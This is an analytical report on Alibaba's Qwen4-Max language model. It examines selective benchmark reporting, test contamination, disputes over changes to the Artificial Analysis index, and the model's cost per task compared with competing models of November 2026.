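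A model's rank can vary so much between tests that a writer can easily pick results that make it look strong or weak. Vals AI ranks the August version of Qwen3.8-Max on many tests. Among 18 of them, the model was in the top fifth on five and in the bottom half on eight. A writer could accurately report only that it came first of 23, fourth of 28 and fifth of 26, or only that it came 25th of 29, 34th of 43 and last of 48.

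Comparisons published around Alibaba's earlier launches were also incomplete. Hsiao observed that in July the company ranked Qwen3.8-Max directly against only one American model, Fable 5. In May, most published comparisons for Qwen3.7-Max used Claude Opus 4.6 even though Opus 4.7 was out, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog. It is unclear from the blog how many of those comparisons came from Alibaba, so the May case is weak evidence that the company habitually publishes incomplete comparisons.

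### How exposure raises a score

Contamination can happen even if a company never deliberately copies the answers into its training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that once tasks, bug discussions, solutions and tests are public, they can get into web-scale training data, the smaller datasets used for later training, or the material an agent searches while it works. Developers can also fit a model to a public test by running the test repeatedly and keeping the version that scores best.

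A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

public score = (1 − c) × a + c × s

A model's test score depends partly on how many of the tasks it has already seen. A model that solves 60% of new tasks and 95% of familiar ones would score 67% on a test where a fifth of the tasks were familiar. The extra seven points wouldn't carry over to a customer's own software.

A model can gain a narrow lead by having seen only a few of the test tasks before. Suppose Qwen4-Max were exactly as good as Opus 5.5 on unseen DeepSWE tasks, with a pass rate of 74.2%, and always solved the ones it had seen. To reach 75.7%, it would need to have seen about 6% of the test, or seven of the 113 tasks. Nobody has shown that it had seen any.

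Training towards a test's format is harder to detect because the training data may not contain any actual test tasks. A company can generate thousands of practice problems that look like the benchmark's, each with a software project, a description of a bug and a hidden set of checks, and reward the model whenever the checks pass. The model learns useful skills this way, such as how to find the right file and when to run the existing tests, but it also learns what these checks usually cover. If the reward depends only on the checks, training doesn't reward the model for writing code that a colleague could maintain.

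The best-documented case of a public coding test losing its value is SWE-bench Verified, which the American company OpenAI helped create. It is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that 93 paid professional developers had screened for ambiguous descriptions and broken tests. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts that OpenAI had audited 138 of the tasks and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, or about 82. At least 16.4% of the full set therefore had flawed tests.

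Some of those tests rejected working repairs because the tests required a detail that wasn't in the bug description. For example, a test might accept only a new function with a particular name, although any name would work. A model that has seen the original repair can reproduce the name, while other models have to guess it. On such a task, having seen the repair helps more than skill does, and a high score can be a sign that the model has seen it.

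### Public tests against private and new ones

The usual way to check for exposure is to test the same model on new tasks. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) notes that current models solve more than 90% of the problems in the older public sets HumanEval and MBPP on the first try. Leading models do substantially worse on newer benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which use only problems published after a model's training data ends. The paper is summarizing other researchers' experiments, and its summary doesn't show how large the drop would be for the coding agents of late 2026, which work on whole projects rather than short exercises.

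New tasks are useful for this purpose only if they really are new. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote new tasks under rules meant to keep each required change out of the public record. The researchers then checked the tasks against 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, looking for shared project versions, shared identifiers, and similar wording or code. A language model reviewed the closest pairs. The researchers found no duplicates, although a minority of tasks involved the same part of a project as a public task. They continue to monitor the original projects because a developer could later publish a change that reveals a solution.

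The scores in earlier sections allow a rougher comparison between DeepSWE, which anyone can download, and the private FrontierCode:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 (public) | FrontierCode 2.0 (private) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 42 | 32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 25.5 | 50 |

FrontierCode's stricter grading contributes to all three drops, but Kimi's drop is about 20 points larger than the other two. The three models score almost the same on the public test, while Kimi is far behind on the private one, a gap much larger than chance would explain with 132 tasks.

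Contamination or training towards the format would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. DeepSWE may have become too easy to separate the leading models, if they all solve the same easier three-quarters of the tasks. FrontierCode marks the quality of a change as well as whether it works, so Kimi may write working code that a maintainer would reject. The harnesses also differed, as Moonshot ran Kimi's DeepSWE test in Claude Code, whereas Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode in its own harness, Stirrup.

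Scoring rules can change a ranking even when the agents' work stays the same. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers examined three public benchmarks in which an agent has to make existing software run faster, and found that the agents' order depended strongly on the scoring rule. They also reran the official solutions to 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine. These met the benchmarks' own validity rules every time for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, but for only 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. A model can therefore drop from one coding test to another because a test is unreliable or unusual.

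By Alibaba's own measurement, Qwen4-Max ranks first among the models with known DeepSWE scores, but it is well behind Kimi and Opus 5.5 on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. The results reported at launch don't include its FrontierCode rank. If that turns out to be much lower than its DeepSWE rank, contamination would be one explanation, and the alternatives given for Kimi would also apply.

The timing makes it possible that Alibaba trained on DeepSWE's public tasks or built practice problems like them. The company presented Qwen3.7-Max in May, the revised DeepSWE came out in June, and the next flagship, in August, scored 35 points higher on it. But coding agents were improving quickly anyway, and exposure to DeepSWE can't have produced the nine points that Qwen4-Max later gained over its predecessor on an index that relies mostly on private tests or answers.

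Qwen4-Max's weak Terminal-Bench result is also evidence against the idea that Alibaba trained broadly on public tests, because the Terminal-Bench tasks were just as available to it. If exposure to test tasks raised the DeepSWE score, that exposure was probably narrow or accidental.

### The same problems at other companies

Cursor, a US maker of coding tools, wrote in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that public benchmark scores often correlate only loosely with a model's usefulness in practice. Its reasons included contamination, a poor match with developers' actual work and a narrow focus on whether code works. It also said that narrow, fixed tests can understate the differences between models, which is consistent with the near tie on DeepSWE.

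Cursor's answer was CursorBench, an internal test built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Tasks in the third version require changes to more than twice as many files and lines as those in earlier versions. Other companies can't train on the tasks because they are kept internal, and Cursor says this avoids contamination completely. But Cursor uses CursorBench to test models it sells, much as Alibaba does with Work360. A company may train its model on sessions much like those in the test, which would favour that model over outside ones even if no test task were reused.

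Tencent, another Chinese technology company, raised a similar objection in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) to benchmarks that a company draws from its own users' sessions and keeps closed. Outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks or rule out a bias towards the company's own agent. Tencent therefore published everything in its benchmark, including the reference solutions, and ran it in both its own harness and Claude Code. This lets anyone check the test, but also train on it. A private test run by an organisation that sells no competing model avoids both the training problem and the bias towards a company's own agent, though outsiders have to trust that organisation.

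Terminal-Bench 4.0 results allow a small check on how honestly vendors report their own models' scores. Alibaba's score for Qwen4-Max is half a point above the rounded independent one, Moonshot's score for Kimi is 1.5 points below, and a score for Opus 5.5 that may be Anthropic's own is at least 2.3 points above. Chance or different settings could explain all three differences, and three models on one test are far too few to rank the companies by honesty. But these results give no reason to think that Alibaba inflates its scores more than its competitors do.

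An American model can also look much weaker on private code. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts in Specific Labs' test on private company software, about half of Fable 5.2's 74.3% on DeepSWE. The private test had only ten tasks, but even the widest estimate of sampling error puts the upper limit for Fable 5.1's score at about 68%. The difference between two neighbouring versions of Fable is unlikely to explain the gap. Harder private tasks might explain it, but without a public test of equal difficulty, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from exposure.

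## The dispute over changes to the Artificial Analysis index

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max 20 days after Artificial Analysis introduced the version of its index that ranked the model behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some users accuse Artificial Analysis of changing the index whenever Chinese models get close to the top. The changes lowered Chinese models' scores more than American models' scores, but there is little public evidence that this was the purpose.

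### Qwen3.8-Max's lead in August

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor to Qwen4-Max, on 3 August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in *Artificial Analysis榜单* that the model had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index with a score of 55.4, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The previous best score by a Chinese model was Kimi K3's 50.1.

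The Agentic Index is narrower than the Intelligence Index. At the time, it averaged two of the Intelligence Index's tests: GDPval-AA (in which agents produce professional documents) and τ³-Banking (which simulates support work at a bank). The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported that Qwen3.8-Max had 56 points on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3 had 57. Alibaba's lead over Opus 5 on the Agentic Index was apparently a tenth of a point, effectively a tie.

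The lead ended almost at once, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of the index on 6 August and called it a minor update. Users then saw Opus 5 in first place with 59.2 and Qwen3.8-Max in second with 58.4. An employee of the firm replied that the upgrade had already been planned, that such updates were normal, and that Qwen3.8-Max was still a very impressive release.

Artificial Analysis had been using a Qwen model, a Gemini model and OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark answers on three tests. In the update, it replaced all three models with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which it said it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. The change looks bad for the firm, but it can't have caused Alibaba to lose its lead, because none of those tests counted towards the Agentic Index.

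The order probably changed because Sierra, the company that maintains τ³-Banking, released a new version that corrected errors in how the test scored agents that ran into a problem and recovered. The update also seems to have helped Alibaba on the main index, where most models moved by less than a point. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the model's score there as 58, up from 56.

### What each version changed

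Artificial Analysis had been replacing tests since well before August. When it launched version 4 in January, it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. These are the larger revisions since then:

| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed | Weight of tests with private tasks or answers |
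|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (16 June) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 | IFBench | 20% |
| 4.2 (4 September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 (7 September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | τ³-Banking | 45% |
| 5 (27 October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, new versions of HLE, CritPt and AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench in June because it was saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same reason for removing GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and added that more private tests would make it harder for companies to game the index. For version 4.3, the firm also cited harder agent tasks and a wider range of office work.

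Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lowers scores and can widen the gaps between models, even if no model gets worse. Suppose two models score 92% and 90% on an easy test and 60% and 50% on a hard one. Their averages are 76% and 70%, a gap of six points. If a second hard test replaces the easy one and the models score 55% and 40% on it, their averages fall to 57.5% and 45%, and the gap grows to 12.5 points.

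The accusers' best argument is that GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, the two tests behind Qwen3.8-Max's lead, went from 34% of the main index in August to none of it by the end of October. Qwen3.8-Max had ranked second to Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, and Artificial Analysis gave no separate reason for removing that test when it announced version 5. The removal does fit the firm's general policy of relying more on private tests, since GDPval-AA's tasks are public, and the firm still runs the test outside the index.

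### How the scores moved

The table shows the models with known scores on more than one version. Version 4.2 is missing because it lasted only three days.

| Model | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 53 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | — | 55 | 46 |
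| GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.AI) | — | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 40 | 34 |

American models also lost points in September. Fable 5 dropped by 10 and Opus 5 by 12, only slightly less than Kimi K3's 13, while Qwen3.8-Max lost 18. The figures for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 date from before the August update, but that is unlikely to affect the comparison much.

In October, Opus 5.5 kept its score and GPT-6 Astra gained four points, while all three Chinese models fell. Qwen3.8-Max's six-point fall may understate the effect of the index change, because its version 5 score is for the improved September model, while its earlier score probably predates that improvement.

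Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the old index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On version 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth, so Kimi was seventh at best. The drop in rank, unlike the drop in points, shows that Kimi fell behind other models.

The best model's lead over the best open-weights model grew from three points to 12. The three-point gap is a misleading measure of how close the race had been, because the lead was 16 points in June and nine in early September, and fell to three only when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, four days before version 5.

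### The accusation and the timing

After Qwen4-Max's release, several users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, alleged that Artificial Analysis had changed its index within days of Chinese models nearing the top, according to GYIBB's digest of user comments. One wrote that "the timing is quite suspicious", and another called the index all but useless. Artificial Analysis doesn't seem to have answered these comments directly, although one of its employees replied to a similar complaint in August.

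The updates did follow the model announcements as closely as the users say. The August update came three days after the release of Qwen3.8-Max, and version 4.2 came a day or two after Alibaba improved that model. Version 5 came four days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had just overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the old index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

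But American companies were releasing models in the same weeks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just before version 4.2 of the index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, a day after version 5 appeared, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With so many releases, an update on almost any date would have been close to the release of a Chinese model.

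Artificial Analysis explained the September date by saying that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during recent major launches, and then decided that it couldn't wait any longer. That would explain why revisions come soon after new models. It also confirms that the firm considers launches when it picks a date, so the users are right that the timing isn't random.

Version 5 was certainly not a reaction to Kimi K3.1 Pro alone. On 4 September, seven weeks before that model came out, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had been working on version 5 for months and that the share of private tests would rise further. Four days would also have been too little time to prepare it. Cognition had to finish FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt had to revise its physics problems, and Artificial Analysis had to run dozens of models on the new tests.

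The September statement is weaker evidence against a broader version of the accusation, that Artificial Analysis began planning version 5 because of Kimi K3 in July and Qwen3.8-Max in August. The June revision is better evidence against it. Artificial Analysis was already removing a saturated test and moving to harder agent tasks when the best open-weights models were far behind, so it evidently didn't need competition from a Chinese model to make such changes.

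### Whether the new tests single out Chinese models

Some of the firm's choices suggest that it wasn't trying to hold Chinese models back. In September, it added AA-Briefcase to the index and gave it 15% of the weight. Kimi K3 had come second on that test in July, with a rating of 1543 to Fable 5's 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Version 5 also kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every American model.

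The move to Terminal-Bench 4.0 may also have helped Kimi because Artificial Analysis switched from the Terminus 2 harness to mini-swe-agent at the same time. Moonshot could not use extended reasoning with Terminus 2 when it tested an earlier Kimi model, so the old harness might have limited later Kimi models too.

Different weights wouldn't have changed the results much, though they are the part of the index that Artificial Analysis could most easily have adjusted at the last moment, after seeing Kimi K3.1 Pro's results. If the firm had moved five percentage points each from FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science to Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi's best test, that test would have counted for 20% of the index. Opus 5.5 would still have led by about nine points.

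The choice of tests had a larger effect. Version 5 removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, halved GDP.pdf's share, and gave the freed 30% of the index's weight to two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. The new tests contribute about 6.8 points to Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the other seven contribute about 5.2. The whole lead was only three points on the old version, so Kimi may have been ahead of Opus 5.5 on the removed tests, or the new versions of the remaining tests may have widened the gap.

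In either case, the old index suited Kimi better. That could be because some companies had trained their models on tasks similar to its public tests, which raised their scores. However, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond contribute the most to Opus 5.5's lead, and neither belongs to the private 60% of the index. Terminal-Bench-Science is new enough that companies had little time to train on it. HLE-Diamond's questions come from an exam that has been public since early 2025, and Kimi still did far worse on them than Opus 5.5. Kimi is evidently weaker at hard academic questions, whether or not they are secret.

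Most outside rankings are closer to version 5 of the index than to version 4.3. Version 4.3 had Kimi K3.1 Pro two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while version 5 has it 11 points behind. Arena's voters put GPT-6 Astra 81 rating points ahead in web development, which means it should win about 61% of direct comparisons. On Agent Arena, Opus 5.5's net improvement was about 15 percentage points higher than Kimi's. Qwen4-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Vals Index in 11th place, so Kimi was 12th at best. A few newer models had come out by then, but probably not enough to push Kimi down that far from fourth.

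DeepSWE is the main exception, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly tie on it. A user who trusts DeepSWE more than the other rankings therefore has some reason to prefer the old index.

Artificial Analysis also published a comparison more flattering to Chinese models on the day it launched version 5. Its separate Progress Index tracks ability over time, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. A lag of about three months sounds much smaller than a gap of 12 points, and a firm trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to publicize it.

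The accusation matters less for Qwen4-Max than for Kimi, because Artificial Analysis had finalized the tests and weights before Alibaba released the model. Qwen4-Max would probably have scored higher on version 4.3, as every Chinese model in the table did. It might also have been closer to the leaders, but there is no way to tell whether it would have passed Kimi.

### Who has an interest in the result

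Artificial Analysis is a business as well as a tester. Its website offers services and several products, including a tool that recommends models and Optima, which lets customers build their own benchmarks. It is unclear how much of its income comes from AI companies, or whether American ones pay more than Chinese ones. It also works with companies whose models it ranks. In November, for example, it and Google DeepMind launched a test of office work, although that test isn't part of the index.

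Other companies supply parts of the index. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, provides the private tasks for AutomationBench-AA. Cognition owns FrontierCode and sells coding agents, so it benefits if buyers judge coding models by a standard that suits its products. It could also use FrontierCode's private tasks to improve its agents without outsiders being able to tell.

It is less obvious why Cognition would want Chinese models to do badly. China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on FrontierCode in October, as 杨 reported. Removing FrontierCode and scaling up the other weights so they total 100% would also only reduce Opus 5.5's overall lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from 12 points to about 10.5.

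Using American models as judges is a more widespread problem. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, language models grade at least part of the work on AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 60% of the index. These judges may favour models from their own families.

This bias can be checked by looking only at tests without such judges. Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which make up 35% of the index, use automatic checks. On these three tests, weighted as in the index, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 13 to 14 points, slightly more than its lead on the full index. Biased judges are therefore unlikely to be the reason Kimi trails.

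## Score and cost beside the other models of November 2026

Qwen4-Max came out between 28 October and 18 November, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also released large models. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 to 65 in those three weeks. The totals below all come from version 5 of the index, so changes between versions don't affect the comparison.

| Model (effort setting) | Release | Index score | Cost per index task | Price per million tokens, input / output |
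|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 44 | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October | 60 | $7.76 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 9 November | 65 | — | — |
| Muse Ember | By 9 November | 36 | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | About 12 November | — | — | — / $7.50 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 43 | $3.27 | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | By 17 November | 62 | — | $8 / $40 |
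| GPT-6.2 Sol | By 17 November | 57 | About $0.94 | $2 / $10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 18 November | 61 | $6.44 | $3 / $15 |

Two of these figures are calculations. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57, which makes 62, and GPT-6.2 Sol's cost per task at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24, or about $0.94. Hydrogen's date and price come from a weaker source, the software directory page *Qwen4-Max launch* by TrustList. Carbon scored 59 at its launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and 60 in the firm's November articles.

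By 18 November, Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. At least 12 models, including older ones still on sale, scored higher than Qwen4-Max. The nearest was Meta's Muse Wonder, one point ahead. Because the totals are rounded, that gap is too small to matter.

OpenAI released its new models within about a day of Qwen4-Max, and Google released Neon two days after Qwen4-Max. Neon was open to the public from the start, whereas Google had first offered Carbon only to selected users. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app.

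Alibaba stressed cost as much as capability at the launch, but so did its competitors. In Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised leading performance at a lower cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Token price and cost per task

Qwen4-Max has the lowest token prices in the table, among the models whose prices are known. They are also 25% below those of its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, which MapleHill Labs' *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at $2 for input and $6 for output. But a customer pays for a finished piece of work, and the bill depends on three prices and three quantities:

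cost per task = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* reports a weighted average of this cost across the tasks in its index. Cached input for Qwen4-Max costs $0.075 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

The discount matters most for agents, which resend their earlier text at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the record. It sends 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second and 200,000 the last. The total is 10.1 million tokens, although only 200,000 of them are new. At Qwen4-Max's prices, the input would cost:

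- $15.15 if Alibaba charged the full price for everything;
- $1.04 if all the repeated text came from the cache.

The second figure would be about $2.88 at the old model's prices, so the price cut alone would save this customer 64%, far more than the 25% reduction in the ordinary price.

Caching doesn't always work this well. TrustList lists a separate charge for storing text in the cache, $1.875 per million tokens for five minutes or $3 for an hour, both more than the ordinary input price. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test, the five-minute cache may expire, and the user then has to pay to store the agent's whole record again.

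The results from Artificial Analysis show how much input matters in practice. Schock reports that input makes up 85% to 90% of Qwen4-Max's cost on the index. Of the $3.27 per task, output therefore accounts for only $0.33 to $0.49, which pays for roughly 73,000 to 109,000 tokens. The same calculation is possible for Google's two models, because Artificial Analysis published their output use:

| | Qwen4-Max | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) |
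|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per task | 73,000–109,000 | 123,000 | About 141,000 |
| Cost of output | $0.33–$0.49 | $2.46 | $2.12 |
| Cost of input | $2.78–$2.94 | $5.30 | $4.32 |
| Input cost as a quantity of full-price tokens | 1.9 million | 1.3 million | 1.4 million |

The last row is the input cost divided by the ordinary input price. The actual number of input tokens is higher for all three models because much of the input is cached. Cached text costs 5% of the ordinary price for each model, so the row still compares them fairly.

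Qwen4-Max apparently produces less output than either Gemini model but is billed for 30% to 50% more input. It may take more steps per task or reuse the cache less successfully. So although its prices are 62% lower than Carbon's for input and 78% lower for output, its cost per task is only 58% lower. At Google's prices for Carbon, Qwen4-Max would cost about $9.30 to $9.60 per task, more than Carbon does.

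Qwen4-Max compares much better with Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which cost $10.02 per index task. The new model costs 67% less. It uses about 39% fewer output tokens, and each is 25% cheaper, which cuts the output cost by 54%. The input cost must therefore have fallen by about 69%. Lower prices alone could have cut it by at most 70%, and only if the old model's entire input cost had been for cached text, so Qwen4-Max probably also uses fewer input tokens per task.

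### Models with a higher score and a lower cost

The clearest problem for Alibaba's claim of good value is GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling when Qwen4-Max came out. At max effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task. Qwen4-Max scored 43 and cost $3.27 per task, about 2.6 times as much.

GPT-6.1 Sol's tokens cost a third more than Qwen4-Max's for input and more than twice as much for output. OpenAI charged 10% of the ordinary input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra and 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even with cached text at 5%, the tokens Qwen4-Max used would have cost about $4.70 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. GPT-6.1 Sol must therefore have finished the tasks with little more than a quarter as many tokens, weighted by price.

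These are the models with a known score and cost, sorted by how they compare with Qwen4-Max's 43 points and $3.27:

| Compared with Qwen4-Max | Model (effort setting) | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score, lower cost | GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Higher score, higher cost | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | About $3.67 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon (high) | 60 | Under $3.88 |
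| | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | $7.68 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | $10.04 |
| Lower score, lower cost | Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
| Lower score, higher cost | Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

Of the models in the table, Qwen4-Max beats only its predecessor on both score and cost. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, probably belongs in the top group too. Artificial Analysis listed its cost as $0.96 in October, when it was among the ten highest-scoring models in the firm's comparison.

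A model is on the Pareto frontier for score and cost per task if no other model scores at least as high for less money. Artificial Analysis found that on 17 November only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on this frontier. Qwen4-Max wasn't on it, and neither were Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, which puts a model on the frontier whatever it costs, so its place there doesn't show whether it is good value for money.

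Qwen4-Max compares almost as poorly with Gemini 4 Neon as with GPT-6.1 Sol. At high effort, Neon matches Carbon's 60 points for less than half of Carbon's standard cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon therefore costs less than $3.88 per task, at most 61 cents more than Qwen4-Max, and scores 17 points higher.

Even Claude Opus 5.5, one of the expensive models in the table, may do better than Qwen4-Max for the same money. If its score rises by the same amount with each doubling of cost between its low and max settings, Opus 5.5 would score about 47 at $3.27. This is a rough estimate, since its actual scores at the middle settings could be well above or below that trend.

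Qwen4-Max could also compare better at a lower effort setting, but only one setting has a published score. A lower setting would have to cut its cost by 61% to match GPT-6.1 Sol's. Even with no loss of accuracy, Qwen4-Max would still be 12 points behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a closer match. TecStudio reports that Qwen4-Max costs about 11% less per task, which puts Kimi at about $3.67. The choice is therefore between saving about 40 cents per task and gaining three index points, most of which come from command-line work. Kimi's price may also be easier to reduce. TechNode reported on 5 November that Moonshot had released the model's weights, so other companies can run it and may undercut Moonshot. Resellers can offer access to Qwen4-Max, but Alibaba controls the supply.

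### Cost in coding work

The index is a poor guide to what a coding agent costs, because only a quarter of it is coding. Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside tools that developers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. Its costs in November were high:

| Model and tool | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
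| Claude Opus 5.5 (max), Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

The three scores are practically equal, but Fable 5.2 costs more than twice as much as Neon. Alibaba's DeepSWE score suggests that developers could get similar results from Qwen4-Max for some work, which would save them a lot of money. That saving is a guess, because the launch coverage included no Coding Agent Index result for Qwen4-Max.

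OpenAI's newer models look less dominant here than on the main index. GPT-6.2 Astra tied with GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis traced the drop to a test of questions about code, on which the newer Sol more often left out key facts. A team that wants a cheap model for understanding an existing program may be better off with GPT-6.1 Sol, even though GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher overall and costs less.

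### Launch discounts

Google halved Carbon's prices to $2 for input and $10 for output until 30 November. If the discount also applied to cached text, Carbon cost about $3.88 per index task, 19% more than Qwen4-Max, and scored 17 points higher. Only customers with access to Carbon could get that price. The tables use the standard cost of $7.76, which applies again from December.

Alibaba may have offered far larger discounts. GYIBB, drawing on user comments, mentions 80% off during the day and 92% off at night, Beijing time, until 25 November. If these discounts applied to the whole bill, they would have reduced the cost per index task to $0.65 during the day and $0.26 at night, making Qwen4-Max cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers in the United States would have got the larger discount during much of their working day.

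It is unclear who could get these prices. The discounts may have applied only to the Token Plan, the subscription through which customers had used the preview. That plan also closed on 25 November, according to TrustList. A bill from the model's first nine days may reflect the discounted rate, and the same work could cost five to twelve times as much at the full price.

Alibaba's prices also vary slightly by region. In Beijing, the ordinary rates are $1.413 and $4.24, about 6% below the international ones.

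### Who might still choose Qwen4-Max

Companies already using Qwen3.8-Max have the best reason to choose Qwen4-Max. Artificial Analysis measured a nine-point gain at a third of the cost, and Arena's voters also preferred the new model for web development. They may have built their software around Alibaba's service, so switching suppliers would take work that upgrading doesn't.

Buyers who can't or won't use American models have a harder choice, between Qwen4-Max and Kimi. Qwen4-Max ranked above Kimi on Agent Arena and clearly led in web development, but the two were nearly level on the Vals Index. Kimi is better for command-line work. It is also the only one of the two that companies can run on their own machines, because Moonshot released its weights in early November.

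The case for Qwen4-Max is weaker for web development without that restriction. Its rating was close to GPT-6 Astra's, at about half the cost per index task. But by 22 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had entered Arena's web-development ranking above Qwen4-Max, and it costs less than a third as much on the index. 一水 also puts Qwen4-Max in the world's top five for slides and spreadsheets, but it is unclear which ranking this refers to.

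Low token prices help most when the job, rather than the model, determines how many tokens it takes. Suppose a company wants a 100,000-token contract summarized, and the model produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning and text. Qwen4-Max would charge about $0.17. GPT-6.2 Sol would charge $0.25, including $0.20 just to read the contract. Its efficiency as an agent can't make up for the higher input price here, unless it splits the contract into far fewer tokens. Qwen4-Max would stay cheaper until it wrote about 11,000 more tokens than GPT-6.2 Sol.

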